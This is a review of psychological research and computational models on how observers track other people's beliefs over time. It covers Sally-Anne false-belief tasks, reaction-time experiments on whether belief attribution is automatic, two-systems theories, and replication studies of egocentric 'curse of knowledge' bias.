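# Reasoning about other people's beliefs over time: psychological evidence and computational models

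## What it takes to follow someone's beliefs over time

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and use them to predict what those people will do. We use it constantly, mostly without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Psychologists began studying theory of mind seriously after 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one, and researchers who worked with children began to ask at what age a child has one.

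An attributed belief is a belief that an observer thinks someone else holds. Attributed beliefs go out of date as people learn new things and correct each other, so an observer who wants to stay accurate has to keep updating them, and sometimes has to recall what the other person used to think. Psychologists have done far more research on whether people can attribute beliefs at all than on how they keep those beliefs up to date.

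### The Sally story

The usual test is the false-belief task, in which the observer must report or use an agent's belief that no longer matches reality. The best-known version is a short story about two characters, Sally and Anne. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019) add a final step to the story, which then runs as follows.

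1. Sally puts her marble in a basket.
2. Sally leaves.
3. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
4. Sally comes back for her marble.
5. Anne tells Sally that the marble is in the box.

The standard test stops at step 4. The experimenter asks where Sally will look, and the correct answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by naming its location, without thinking about Sally's mind.

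Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983, and PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reproduces the abstract of their paper. Children aged three to nine followed two sketches in which an object was moved while its owner was away, then pointed to where he would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

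Forgetting explains few of these failures. Four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object started in only about 20% of the cases where they answered wrongly. Most of the children who failed remembered the original location but did not infer that the owner still believed the object was there. The memory check covered only the object's location, so it does not measure how well children remember what someone thought. Wimmer and Perner then continued the sketches, with the owner now wanting either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly identified his belief also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, which he wrongly thought was empty. This suggests that once children had attributed a belief to him, the attribution was stable enough to support a further inference.

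Later studies found the same shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers in children around the world, typically in the preschool years. The meaning of the early failures is less clear. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test of theory of mind*, Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task also makes other demands. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both the old location and the present one, and understand that "where will she look" does not mean "where should she look". Three-year-olds also fail a photograph version in which nobody has a false belief. Someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. At least part of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of a record that no longer matches the world.

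### Four jobs

An observer has to do several things to follow Sally's beliefs through the timeline. At step 1, the observer can form an attributed belief that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. The observer then has to maintain it through steps 2 and 3, which is difficult because the observer's own belief about the marble changes at step 3 and the one attributed to Sally must not. At step 5, the observer has to update the attributed belief. If someone asks afterwards why Sally was heading for the basket when she came in, the observer has to retrieve the belief she held before Anne spoke.

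There is some evidence that inferring a mental state, storing it and using it each take separate effort. Yeung and Cheung (2024), in *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults*, distinguish these three steps. They cite experiments in which participants read a sentence stating what a character believes, so they don't have to infer it. Children and adults still have difficulty, so some of the difficulty must come from keeping the belief in mind or using it.

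Yeung and Cheung also describe one account of how maintenance might work, the mental files theory of Perner and his colleagues. An observer keeps a "regular" file on an object for what she knows about it, and a "vicarious" file for what another person thinks about it, which usually starts as a copy of the first. When Anne moves the marble, the observer changes the regular file to "box". The vicarious file for Sally stays at "basket", because Sally had no way of knowing about the move. Once Anne tells Sally, that file has to change too, but the two-file account leaves open whether the old entry is kept. If the observer writes "box" over "basket", Sally's earlier belief is no longer in the file, and the observer will have to reconstruct it from something else.

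Updating also requires judging which events should change a person's mind. Jin and colleagues tested this with 60 Korean infants aged 14 to 18 months. The infants watched a woman put a ball in a box. While she was away, a second woman moved it to a cup. When the first woman returned, half the infants heard the second tell her "The ball is in the cup!" and half heard only "The ball and the cup!" Infants look longer at events they do not expect. Those who heard the full sentence looked longer when the first woman reached for the box, while those who heard the fragment looked longer when she reached for the cup. Both utterances name the ball and the cup, so a simple association between words and objects would not produce this reversal. Jin and colleagues conclude that infants expect only explicit information to correct a false belief. Researchers still disagree about whether infants understand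 false beliefs at all, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years.

### Three questions about one belief

The sequence of beliefs that an agent holds as events unfold is a belief trajectory. Sally's is short: "basket" from step 1, "box" from step 5. The standard test samples it at one moment, with one question. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, object that such a snapshot leaves out how an observer maintains beliefs and gets back to earlier ones, and their DToM-Track test for language models adds questions about the past. Applied to Sally after step 5, the main types look like this:

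| Type of question | Example | Correct answer | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-belief question | Where does Sally think the marble is? | In the box | Her latest belief |
| Prior-belief question | Where did Sally think it was before Anne spoke? | In the basket | The belief that the latest one replaced |
| Question about the change | When did Sally change her mind? | When Anne told her | The point in the story at which her belief changed |

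The current-belief question is the classic false-belief question at step 4, but it becomes easy after step 5. Sally's belief, the observer's belief and the truth now coincide, so an observer could answer correctly without considering Sally's mind. Only Sally's past belief differs from reality. If people then do well on the current-belief question and badly on the prior-belief question, they may have tracked the new belief and forgotten the old one, or they may have been reporting reality all along. A story in which Anne lies and says that the marble is in a drawer would distinguish between these explanations.

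Psychologists have long asked children about their own earlier beliefs. In one task, a child guesses that a sweet tube holds sweets, sees that it holds a pencil, and is then asked what she first thought was inside. Bloom and German note that younger children typically fail to report their earlier mistake. This is evidence about children's access to their own former beliefs, and it may or may not apply to their understanding of other people's former beliefs.

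### Working it out now or later

An observer can reach the answer "basket" in more than one way. One is to work out an agent's belief as events happen and store it for later, which Király, Oláh and colleagues (2018) call prospective attribution in *Retrospective attribution of false beliefs in 3-year-old children*. At step 1, the observer registers that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, remembers this while Anne interferes, and uses it at step 4. The observer does not need to remember how the belief arose, or even notice at step 3 that it has become false.

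Retrospective attribution means working out the belief later, from memory of past events. The observer stores nothing about Sally's mind. When the question comes at step 4, the observer recalls that Sally put the marble in the basket and was out of the room when Anne moved it, and concludes that Sally must still think it is in the basket. This avoids tracking beliefs that nobody may ever ask about, but it fails if the observer has forgotten any relevant detail.

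Both methods give "basket", so we can't tell from a correct answer on the standard task which one a child used. An observer might also combine them, giving no thought to Sally's beliefs until Anne touches the marble, then working out from memory what Sally last saw and carrying that forward to step 4. Király and colleagues doubt that people rely on retrospective attribution alone, because it would require faster and more accurate recall of events than even adults have. To test retrospective attribution on its own, an experimenter has to withhold a crucial fact until the events are over. Király and colleagues did this in an experiment where children learned only afterwards whether a witness could see through her sunglasses.

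### When Sally changes her mind and when the observer does

An observer's record of Sally's belief can change for two reasons. The first is that her belief changes. In an example from Király, Oláh and Kovács (2023), *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?*, Sally happens to look into the box, sees the marble and acquires a new belief, so the observer updates the record. The second is that the record was wrong. Suppose the observer learns, after step 4, that Sally had been watching through the keyhole the whole time. She has known where the marble is since step 3, so the observer must correct the record even though her belief has not just changed.

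An update adds a new stage to the belief trajectory, while a correction changes a stage that the observer had already filled in. The difference affects the answer to the prior-belief question, which asks what Sally believed as she came through the door. If she looked into the box afterwards, the answer is still "basket". If she had been at the keyhole, the answer is "box", and the observer had been wrong about her belief from step 3 onwards.

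Correcting an attributed belief also requires remembering more. An observer who had stored only "Sally thinks it is in the basket" could not tell that the keyhole mattered. Király and colleagues therefore conjecture that people store an attributed belief together with the grounds for it, for example "she did not see the move, so she still thinks it is in the basket". When the grounds turn out to be wrong, the attribution is no longer justified, and the observer knows to work out the belief again.

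### Beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat watches her through the window, but she does not notice him. Ayla now wrongly believes that Murat thinks the chocolate is in the drawer.

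Children pass spoken tasks about a single person's false belief at around four, and second-order tasks one to three years later. Second-order tasks require the observer to keep more beliefs separate. When Murat passes the window, for example, the observer has to update Murat's belief about the chocolate but leave Ayla's belief about Murat unchanged.

### The kinds of memory involved

Psychologists usually divide remembering into encoding (taking information in), storage and retrieval. They also distinguish several memory systems, of which two matter most here. Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, define working memory as the system that holds and manipulates information for a current task. It works over seconds and has a very limited capacity. Episodic memory is memory for particular events in a person's own past. Keeping in mind that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, while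 Anne moves it elsewhere, seems to use working memory, and reconstructing Sally's belief afterwards seems to use episodic memory. The match is loose, because an observer who attributes a belief prospectively and needs it next week will have to store it somewhere more durable than working memory.

Interference is difficulty in retrieving one memory because a similar one competes with it. A recency effect favours the latest item, either in memory or in the weight that a piece of evidence receives in a judgement. After step 5, both would push an observer towards "box", because "basket" and "box" are similar answers to the same question about the same person, and "box" is the newer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that retrieving a prior belief may be a distinct difficulty, even for someone who attributes current beliefs accurately. As a claim about people, this extrapolates from general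 findings on memory and judgement, and it needs experiments in which participants have to remember another person's belief.

### What a computational model can predict

At a minimum, a computational model given the first four steps should output the right answer, "basket". This is a weak test because a model can pass it either by storing Sally's belief at step 1 or by reconstructing the belief at step 4.

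Children's wrong answers are more informative. In the chocolate story as told so far, a child could wrongly answer "toy box" either by reporting where the chocolate is or by reporting where Murat believes it is. Arslan and colleagues used a version in which the mother in the story later moves the chocolate to the TV stand, so the two mistakes lead to different answers. Before they collected any data, one of their two models predicted that children who failed would tend to report Murat's belief. When they tested 72 five- and six-year-olds, 65% of the wrong answers reported Murat's belief and 29% gave the chocolate's real location. The other model had not predicted this, although both models simulated children learning to give the same correct answer.

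A process model, which specifies the steps and memory operations behind a judgement, can also predict how long the judgement takes. Many process models are built on a cognitive architecture, a general-purpose simulation of human thinking with standard durations for basic operations, such as 200 milliseconds to press a key once the decision is made and the finger is ready. Response times could in principle distinguish between accounts that predict the same answers. Observers should slow down while watching the story if they attribute Sally's belief prospectively, and after the question if they attribute it retrospectively. Arslan and colleagues warn that modellers can fit almost any set of results by adjusting enough parameters, so they prefer to keep an architecture's default values unless there is a good reason to change them.

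## Reaction-time experiments on attributing beliefs

Observers should answer a question about a belief faster if they have attributed the belief prospectively than if they have to attribute it retrospectively. Since 2006 psychologists have used this difference to study whether adults attribute beliefs automatically. A process is automatic in this sense if the right input triggers it whether or not the person intends it or needs the result, much as most adults cannot look at a word without reading it.

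### Surprise questions about a belief

Apperly, Riggs and colleagues (2006), in *Is belief reasoning automatic?*, showed students videos of about 50 seconds each. A man had hidden an object in one of two boxes, and the students had to find it.

1. A woman looks into both boxes.
2. She puts a marker on one box to show where she thinks the object is, and leaves the room.
3. The man swaps the two boxes, which makes her belief false. (In half of the key videos he moves the object between the boxes in plain view instead.)
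4. As the woman comes back, the video stops and a sentence appears. The participant answers yes or no.
5. The video resumes, and at the end the participant points to the box with the object in it.

The participants needed the marker to find the object, so at step 2 they had a reason to consider what the woman knew. After the swap, her belief no longer helped them. The sentence appeared about 3, 6 or 9 seconds later and was either a belief probe, such as "She thinks that it's in the box on the left", or a reality probe, such as "It's true that it's in the box on the right". The data came from 24 of the 80 videos. The rest were fillers with other events, questions or correct answers, which made it hard for participants to guess what was coming.

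Three groups of 24 students watched the same videos with different instructions. Students whose instructions mentioned only the object answered belief probes more slowly than reality probes (t(23) = 3.51). For a group of this size, a t-value above about 2.07 is statistically significant. Students told to track both the object and the woman's belief showed no reliable difference (t = 0.27), and neither did those told to track only her belief (t = 0.24).

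If belief sentences took longer to read or think about, students should have responded to them more slowly in all three groups, whatever their instructions. They were slower only when nobody had asked them to follow the woman's belief, which suggests that these students worked out her belief after reading the probe. They also made slightly more mistakes on belief probes (12%) than on reality probes (8%), so they were not trading speed for accuracy.

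The delay before the probe (3, 6 or 9 seconds) made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the students inferred the woman's belief only when probed. If they had been slowly working it out in the background after the swap, those who got a late probe should have had the answer ready more often.

Apperly and colleagues concede that part of the process could still be automatic. In Alan Leslie's account, an automatic mechanism proposes candidate beliefs and a separate process selects one of them. Someone watching the videos might automatically generate both "she thinks it's on the left" and "she thinks it's on the right", and choose between them only when asked. The response times cannot rule this out. Apperly and colleagues reply that attributing a belief means assigning a particular content to a particular person, and that the students had not finished this when the probe appeared.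 Their conclusion that belief reasoning is not automatic therefore applies to the completed attribution.

### Did people work out the belief and then lose it?

Cohen and German (2009), in *Encoding of others' beliefs without overt instruction*, pointed out that the two probes tested information that participants had acquired at different times. Participants had last updated the object's location shortly before the probe, when the man moved it, but they had learned the woman's belief much earlier, when she placed her marker. They may have attributed the belief immediately and forgotten it by the time of the probe.

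To test this, Cohen and German made new videos in which the man moves the object first and the woman then places her marker on the wrong container. The probe follows about 3 seconds after the marker, compared with about 23 seconds in the original order. In the first experiment, 48 students were told to track only the object. Cohen and German analysed only the videos in which the man moved the object in plain view, because the students then knew where it was without the woman's clue. In a second experiment, 39 other students had to track the woman's belief instead.

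| Students' instructions | Type of probe | Marker 3 seconds earlier | Marker 23 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the object | Belief | 2,197 ms | 2,783 ms |
| Track the object | Reality | 2,577 ms | 2,678 ms |
| Track the belief | Belief | 2,427 ms | 2,562 ms |

When the marker was recent, students tracking the object answered belief probes 380 milliseconds faster than reality probes, although their instructions didn't mention beliefs. They answered belief probes 586 milliseconds slower when the marker was older. The delay had no significant effect on their answers about reality, or on the belief answers of students who were tracking the belief. Cohen and German tentatively conclude that people encode a belief when they see evidence of it, but that unless they have a reason to maintain it, it then decays or other mental activity interferes with it.

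This account can explain most of the 2006 results. The students who weren't told to track the belief would have lost it and had to reconstruct it. The account also fits the flat result across 3, 6 and 9 seconds if the students had already lost the belief by the earliest probe, but then all three delays were too long to test the account.

The account fits Cohen and German's own data less well. If people had lost the belief after 23 seconds, they should have answered belief probes more slowly than reality probes, as in the 2006 experiment. The difference was only 105 milliseconds and not significant. They were also not reliably slower than the students who had tracked the belief all along. Cohen and German suggest that leaving out the videos with swapped boxes may have removed the effect, because following a hidden object leaves less capacity for maintaining a belief. But Apperly and colleagues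 had found no difference between videos with and without swapped boxes. Each student also contributed only three test trials per condition, so the failure to replicate could be noise.

The fast answers after 3 seconds are also ambiguous. A recent marker would make the belief easier to retrieve if people had stored it, but it would also make the belief easier to work out from scratch, because the evidence is fresh. Cohen and German showed that the age of the evidence matters, but not that people had used the evidence to attribute a belief before the question came. They say it would be premature to treat their results as evidence for automatic belief reasoning.

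### The cost of a belief that nobody has to infer

In *The cost of thinking about false beliefs*, Apperly, Back and colleagues (2008) tested adults on beliefs that were stated directly. According to Yeung and Cheung, participants read one sentence about what an object is really like and another about what a person believes. The belief could match reality, contradict it, or concern a different object. Each trial contained only one belief, so participants did not have to keep track of what different people believed.

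Adults performed worse when the belief and reality conflicted. *The cost of thinking about false beliefs* attributes this to holding the conflicting information in mind and using it for a later judgement, rather than to taking it in. But the conflict alone probably does not explain the slow responses to belief probes in the 2006 experiment, because the students who had to track the woman's belief faced the same conflict and answered both kinds of probe equally quickly.

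In *Two sources of evidence on the non-automaticity of true and false belief*, Back and Apperly (2010) found that people took extra time to answer about a character's belief even when the belief was true. They extended the surprise-probe method, showing sequences of pictures in which an object's location and a character's belief about it often changed, and interrupting them with unpredictable probe pictures. The experiment tested whether people attribute true beliefs by default, as some theorists hold. True beliefs should be easy to attribute because they involve no conflict, so an observer could assume that other people know whatever she knows.

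Response times also depended on how much reason participants had to think about beliefs. Back and Apperly therefore describe belief attribution as "spontaneous" but not automatic. People may do it without instructions when the task gives them a reason to, but not otherwise. This distinction is more useful than one between always attributing beliefs and doing so only when asked. It also fits everyday life, where we have a reason to follow the beliefs of someone we are arguing with but usually not those of a stranger across the street.

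### Detecting a ball

A probe that begins "She thinks" might itself prompt people to consider what the woman is thinking. Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010), in *The Social Sense*, avoided mentioning beliefs. They showed 24 adults 40 short animations in which a ball rolls behind a screen on a table while a cartoon character watches. The ball then either stays there or leaves, and the character goes away either before or after the ball's last move. At the end, the character comes back and the screen drops. Participants had to press a button as soon as they saw a ball. The ball was there half the time, regardless of what the participant or the character had reason to believe.

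People detect things faster when they expect them. If participants also keep track of the character's belief, and store it in much the same form as their own, they should be quicker when only the character expects the ball. Participants did respond faster in these animations than in ones where neither they nor the character had reason to expect a ball (t(23) = 2.42). This speed-up did not differ significantly from the one produced by their own expectation.

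In a second experiment, a pile of boxes slid into view at the end in place of the character, and the effect remained. In a third, the boxes stood there throughout, no character appeared, and the effect disappeared. This seemed to show that the effect depended on the character's belief and not on the ball's movements. Kovács and colleagues also ran looking-time experiments on 7-month-old infants and concluded that people automatically compute others' beliefs from that age.

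Phillips, Ong and colleagues (2015), in *Reconsidering Automatic Theory of Mind*, ran 13 experiments on the adult version of the task. They reproduced every significant comparison three times, twice online and once in the laboratory. But participants were rather slow when they and the character both expected the ball, which should have been the easiest case if they were tracking the character's beliefs.

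The explanation turned out to be an attention check. Kovács and colleagues had asked participants to press a different button when the character left. A character who leaves before the ball's last move ends up with a false belief, while one who leaves after it has a true belief, so the two button presses were closer together in the true-belief animations.

| Who expects a ball | When the character leaves | Speed predicted by belief tracking | Speed that Phillips and colleagues found |
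|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Late | Fast | Slow |
| Only the participant | Early | Fast | Fast |
| Only the character | Early | Fast | Fast |
| Neither | Late | Slow | Slow |

People respond more slowly just after making another response, a long-known effect called the psychological refractory period. On this explanation, participants were fast because they had had longer to recover from pressing the first button, not because the character expected a ball.

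Phillips and colleagues then separated the two explanations. They measured the crossover in the table by how much the effect of the character's belief depended on what the participant believed. Belief tracking gives no reason to expect such a crossover.

| Set-up | Crossover |
|---|---|
| Original design, three replications | 175, 121 and 66 ms |
| A wall permanently blocks the character's view of the ball | 109 ms |
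| No attention check | 22 ms, not significant |
| Check at the same moment in every animation | 12 ms, not significant |
| No character; participants respond to a lightbulb that lights up at the old departure times | 86 ms |
| Character present; lightbulb times unrelated to anyone's belief | 5 and −33 ms, not significant |

The pattern appeared without a character when the timing was uneven, and disappeared with a character present when the timing was even. It also stayed the same when participants had to report that the ball was absent, although a character who expected a ball should then have slowed them down. However, in a larger experiment in which each person did the task both with and without the check, a crossover of 62 milliseconds remained without the check, compared with 140 milliseconds with it.

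The timing explanation also accounts for the control experiment that had seemed convincing. When Kovács and colleagues removed the character, they also removed the departure that participants had to report with an extra button press, so the control could not separate the effect of the character from the effect of the button press.

Phillips and colleagues showed that the detection times reported by Kovács and colleagues cannot support the claim that adults track other people's beliefs automatically. They knew of only one other study with evidence of automatic belief tracking in adults, which measured the paths of people's hand movements. They do not claim to have shown that such tracking never happens, and their experiments do not address the infant results.

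### Two systems, or one?

Before the attention-check problem came to light, the findings seemed contradictory. Adults were slow to answer questions about beliefs, yet infants and adults seemed to respond to beliefs quickly and without trying. In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that humans have two systems for reasoning about beliefs. According to Cognition and Culture's *Belief ascription in infants and children*, they were motivated by a conflict between efficiency and flexibility. Following a conversation or a game requires fast answers, but anything may turn out to be relevant to what someone believes, and considering all of it takes time.

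The efficient system saves time by tracking something simpler than belief, which Apperly and Butterfill call a registration: a relation between an agent, an object and a place. In the Sally story, the system would record roughly that Sally last encountered the marble in the basket, and so predict that she will go there. It cannot represent how she thinks of the marble. The flexible system can represent beliefs, including beliefs about what an object is, but it draws heavily on attention and working memory.

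The theory predicts that the efficient system should cope with mistakes about where something is but fail with mistakes about what it is. Edwards and Low looked for this failure in response times in *Reaction time profiles of adults' action prediction reveal two mindreading systems*. Forty adults first watched an actor happily take blue toys out of a box and ignore red ones (the colours were reversed for half of the participants). They then saw sequences of still pictures. In the key sequences, the actor watches an object enter the box, a blind comes down in front of her, and the object leaves without her seeing it. Participants had to choose quickly between a picture of her reaching for the box and one of her sitting still.

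In the location version, the object was a plain blue or red ball. Participants were fastest, by at least 348 milliseconds, when the actor wrongly thought that a blue ball was in the box. Edwards and Low suggest that the efficient system had predicted a reach, which prepared the participant's own hand to move.

In the identity version, the object was a toy robot dog, blue on one side and red on the other, and the actor saw the opposite side from the participant. Participants were fastest, by at least 312 milliseconds, when the actor had seen the red side go into the box. They correctly answered that she would not reach, but responded as quickly as if they had expected her to. Errors were rare in both versions, at 6% and 9%. The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, in which 20 students were told to focus on the object's location.

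Edwards and Low conclude that participants used the flexible system to choose the right picture, while the efficient system used the colour they saw themselves and prepared them for the wrong action. A single system that represented the actor's real belief should have made people fastest whenever she thought something blue was in the box. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who favours a single system, objects that tasks like this also require people to mentally rotate the object. Edwards and Low answer that accuracy was high in both versions, and that other researchers have found the same limit in tasks without rotation.

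A simpler possible explanation is that participants learned an association and prepared to move without registering anything about the actor's point of view. In both of the fast conditions, they saw something blue go into the box while the actor was watching, and in the training videos that sight had always come just before a reach. The experiment included only false beliefs. A comparison with animations in which the actor sees the object leave would help test this explanation, because her belief would be different while the participant still saw blue going in. The experiment shows that a quick response can go with one prediction and a considered choice with another, but it doesn't establish that the quick response came from a system for reading minds.

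Ágnes Kovács has proposed an alternative with a single system. Hegedüs and Király (2022) set out to test it in *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information*. In Kovács's account, an observer first opens a "belief file" for a person and fills in the content later, if at all. For example, you might note that a friend who attended a lecture knows what the exam will cover, even though you don't. Opening the file would be effortless, and the mind would not need a separate system that handles only registrations.

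Hegedüs and Király had 53 adults report whether a rotating box contained an object. In some trials, the open side turned towards a woman on the screen before it reached the participant. In the others, it turned the opposite way, so she never saw inside. Participants responded faster when she had seen inside first, even though they could not know what she had seen. The result fits the idea of an empty file. However, the woman stood on the same side throughout, so the direction of rotation always determined whether she saw inside. Given the problems with the ball-detection task, the experiment needs a control condition without the woman to test whether the direction of rotation alone produces the effect.

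### Beliefs and photographs

Even if attributing beliefs takes effort, people might have mental machinery specially suited to it. To test this, experiments need to compare false beliefs with something else that can conflict with reality, such as an out-of-date photograph, rather than with facts. Cohen and German (2010), in *A reaction time advantage for calculating beliefs over public representations*, reported that people answer faster about beliefs than about comparable records such as notes. But their probes were sentences, and adults may have more practice reading about people's mistaken beliefs than about inaccurate notes.

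In *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023) replaced the sentences with icons. A woman hides a gift in one of two drawers, takes a photo of it and leaves. A man takes the gift out and puts it in either the same drawer or the other one. An icon then shows the participant what to report: where the woman thinks the gift is, where the photo shows it, where it is now, or which drawer is empty.

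Across four experiments with 136 adults, people took an average of 1,035 milliseconds to report the woman's false belief and 1,098 milliseconds to report the "false" photo. The 63-millisecond difference was significant in the pooled data, but in only two of the four experiments when they were analysed separately. There was no difference between true beliefs and accurate photos. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a larger gap of 171 milliseconds, but its participants also had to memorise numbers or patterns while they watched.

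Samuel and colleagues accept that practice could explain the small advantage as well as specialised machinery could. People spend far more time thinking about what others believe than about what is in old photographs. The lack of an advantage for true beliefs does not necessarily count against practice, because people may already have been answering those questions about as fast as they could.

The larger effect in their data is the delay when a belief or photo is out of date. Reporting a false belief took about 100 milliseconds longer than reporting a true one, and reporting a "false" photo took about 167 milliseconds longer than reporting an accurate one. Much of the delay in reporting false beliefs therefore probably comes from the mismatch with the present, which has little to do with minds. Young children's trouble with the photograph task suggested the same.

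Participants in this experiment took no longer to report true beliefs than to report the gift's actual location, which seems to contradict Back and Apperly's results. The difference in instructions may explain the conflict. Samuel and colleagues told participants from the start that they would have to report the woman's belief on some trials, so participants had a reason to work it out while watching.

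### What a response time can show

In the box-swapping experiments, timing began when the sentence appeared, so each response time includes reading the sentence, finding or working out the answer, choosing yes or no, and pressing a key. Subtracting the time for reality probes from the time for belief probes removes the steps they share only if those steps take equally long for both. Researchers can check this by giving other people the same probes with different instructions, which is why the 2006 result deserves more weight than the finding alone that belief questions were slower.

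The extra time that remains after the subtraction could have several causes. The observer may never have attributed the belief, may have attributed it and forgotten it, or may have stored it somewhere that takes effort to search. A fast answer is ambiguous too, because an easy inference may take hardly longer than retrieving a stored belief. And when two conditions with 24 people in each group do not differ significantly, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

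Cohen and German add that the measurements are coarse. A single automatic process usually takes 300 milliseconds or less, while people took two to three seconds to answer these probes. A question asked after the event also measures what the observer still retains, which may be less than they originally worked out. They recommend measuring people during the events, for example with eye tracking or brain imaging. That would avoid the delay, but the ball-detection experiments show that a measure taken without asking a question can pick up other differences between the conditions.

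The box-swapping videos also test only part of following someone's belief. The woman's belief about where the object is stays the same from the moment she places her marker, so the probes measure how easily people can report an unchanged belief after it has become false. To study updating, the experimenter could let her discover the swap and then ask observers where she had thought the object was. Observers who retained her old belief should answer faster than those who replaced it with her new one.

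## Experiments on interference from one's own knowledge

When Anne moves the marble, the observer learns something that Sally does not know. Many psychologists think this knowledge competes with the belief the observer has already attributed to Sally, so the observer keeps thinking of "box" when trying to answer "basket". Egocentric bias is this tendency to rely on one's own knowledge when reporting what someone else believes. It would explain why three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box, and it might also explain why adults take longer to report false beliefs than true ones.

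But people can give egocentric answers for other reasons. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014), in *A new paper and pencil task reveals adult false belief reasoning bias*, describe a game in which one player tells another to move objects around a grid. When the first player asks for "the large cup", the second often reaches for an even larger cup that the first cannot see. In *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023) point out that such players may not realise that the other person's view matters. The stronger claim is that our own knowledge interferes with our reasoning even when we are deliberately working out what someone believes.

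### Two explanations of the bias

The automatic mechanism in Alan Leslie's account, which he and his colleagues consider innate, would generate both "basket" and "box" as candidates for Sally's belief. The observer believes the object is in the box, and this belief is so salient that the observer has to suppress it before attributing a false belief to Sally. If the suppression fails, the observer answers "box".

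The other explanation is anchoring and adjustment. Observers start from their own view and adjust it in stages until it seems right for the other person. They tend to stop too early, so the answer stays too close to their own view. If "basket" and "box" are the only possible answers, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Their predictions differ more when people can answer anywhere on a scale, because stopping early should produce an answer between the other person's belief and the truth.

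Paula Rubio-Fernández and her colleagues doubt that this bias exists. They argue that adults attribute beliefs quickly and accurately, without their own knowledge necessarily interfering. Leslie and Rubio-Fernández both think belief attribution is automatic, so the dispute about bias is separate from the one about automaticity.

### Estimating where Vicki will look

Adults almost always pass the Sally test, so researchers need a more sensitive measure to find any bias. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) used a story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four containers so that the red one stands where the blue one used to be. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look in each container first.

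One group read that Denise had put the violin in the red container and another that she had put it in the purple one. A third group read only that she had moved it to "another container". Vicki knows none of this, so all three groups should give the same estimates. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the red container, in the original experiment and in the largest of seven repetitions by Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*

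| What participants knew | Original, about 50 people per group | Largest repetition, about 300 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Violin is in the red container | 34% | 22% |
| Violin is in the purple container | 19% | 16% |
| Violin has moved, location unknown | 23% | 17% |

Birch and Bloom concluded that adults suffer from a "curse of knowledge", but only when their knowledge points to a plausible answer. Vicki might well look in the red container because it now stands in the spot where she left the violin, but she has no such reason to look in the purple one.

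Across their seven experiments, with 3,074 participants in total, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found an effect in the same direction but less than half the size. Knowing that the violin was in the red container raised estimates for that container by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. The pooled effect was clearly different from zero (t(1902) = 4.57), but they call the result a failure to replicate because the original experiment would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small.

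Their other results make it less clear that the small effect is egocentric. In one experiment, participants who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a higher probability than the uninformed group did (31% against 22%), although this knowledge gave them no reason to favour red. In another experiment, the same knowledge seemed to lower the estimate for red. In the pooled data, knowing that the violin was in the red container did not significantly reduce the probability people gave to the blue one, where Vicki believes it is.

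Samuel's *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (2023) used a similar story about a ball and four boxes. According to O'Connor and colleagues, he too failed to reproduce the original finding in several large experiments. In one, some participants gave extra probability to two boxes the story never mentioned, which knowledge of the ball's location cannot explain. Samuel suggests that egocentric biases are more likely when people deliberate, for example because they are unsure what to answer. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication among student projects published in 2023.

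*The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023), which studied knowledge rather than beliefs, also points to uncertainty. After studying the facts themselves, participants became worse at predicting what novices would know. But they relied less on their own experience as they studied, and reducing that reliance further did not make their estimates more accurate. The paper attributes the errors to a lack of good cues about what other people know.

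### Pointing to a place in a sandbox

Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) developed a version of the Sally test in which people can be wrong by a few inches. *False-belief reasoning from 3 to 92 years of age* (Bernstein, Coolin and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a story in which Sally buries a toy dog in a five-foot sandbox and goes indoors. Ann then digs it up and buries it 14 inches away. Participants do a visual puzzle for 20 seconds, then point to where Sally will look or, in control stories, to where she put the toy before she went inside. The correct place is the same for both questions, so researchers measure egocentric bias by how much closer to the toy's new location participants point on the belief question than on the control question.

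Young adults pointed within three inches of the original location on 67% of belief questions and 81% of memory questions. They pointed to the new location on 14% of belief questions and 8% of memory questions, and between the two locations on 19% and 12%. Anchoring and adjustment would predict the in-between answers, although someone who is unsure might also point to the middle. Coburn and colleagues found a similar difference using a drawing of the container on paper, with 63 of their 81 students drifting further on the belief questions than on the memory questions.

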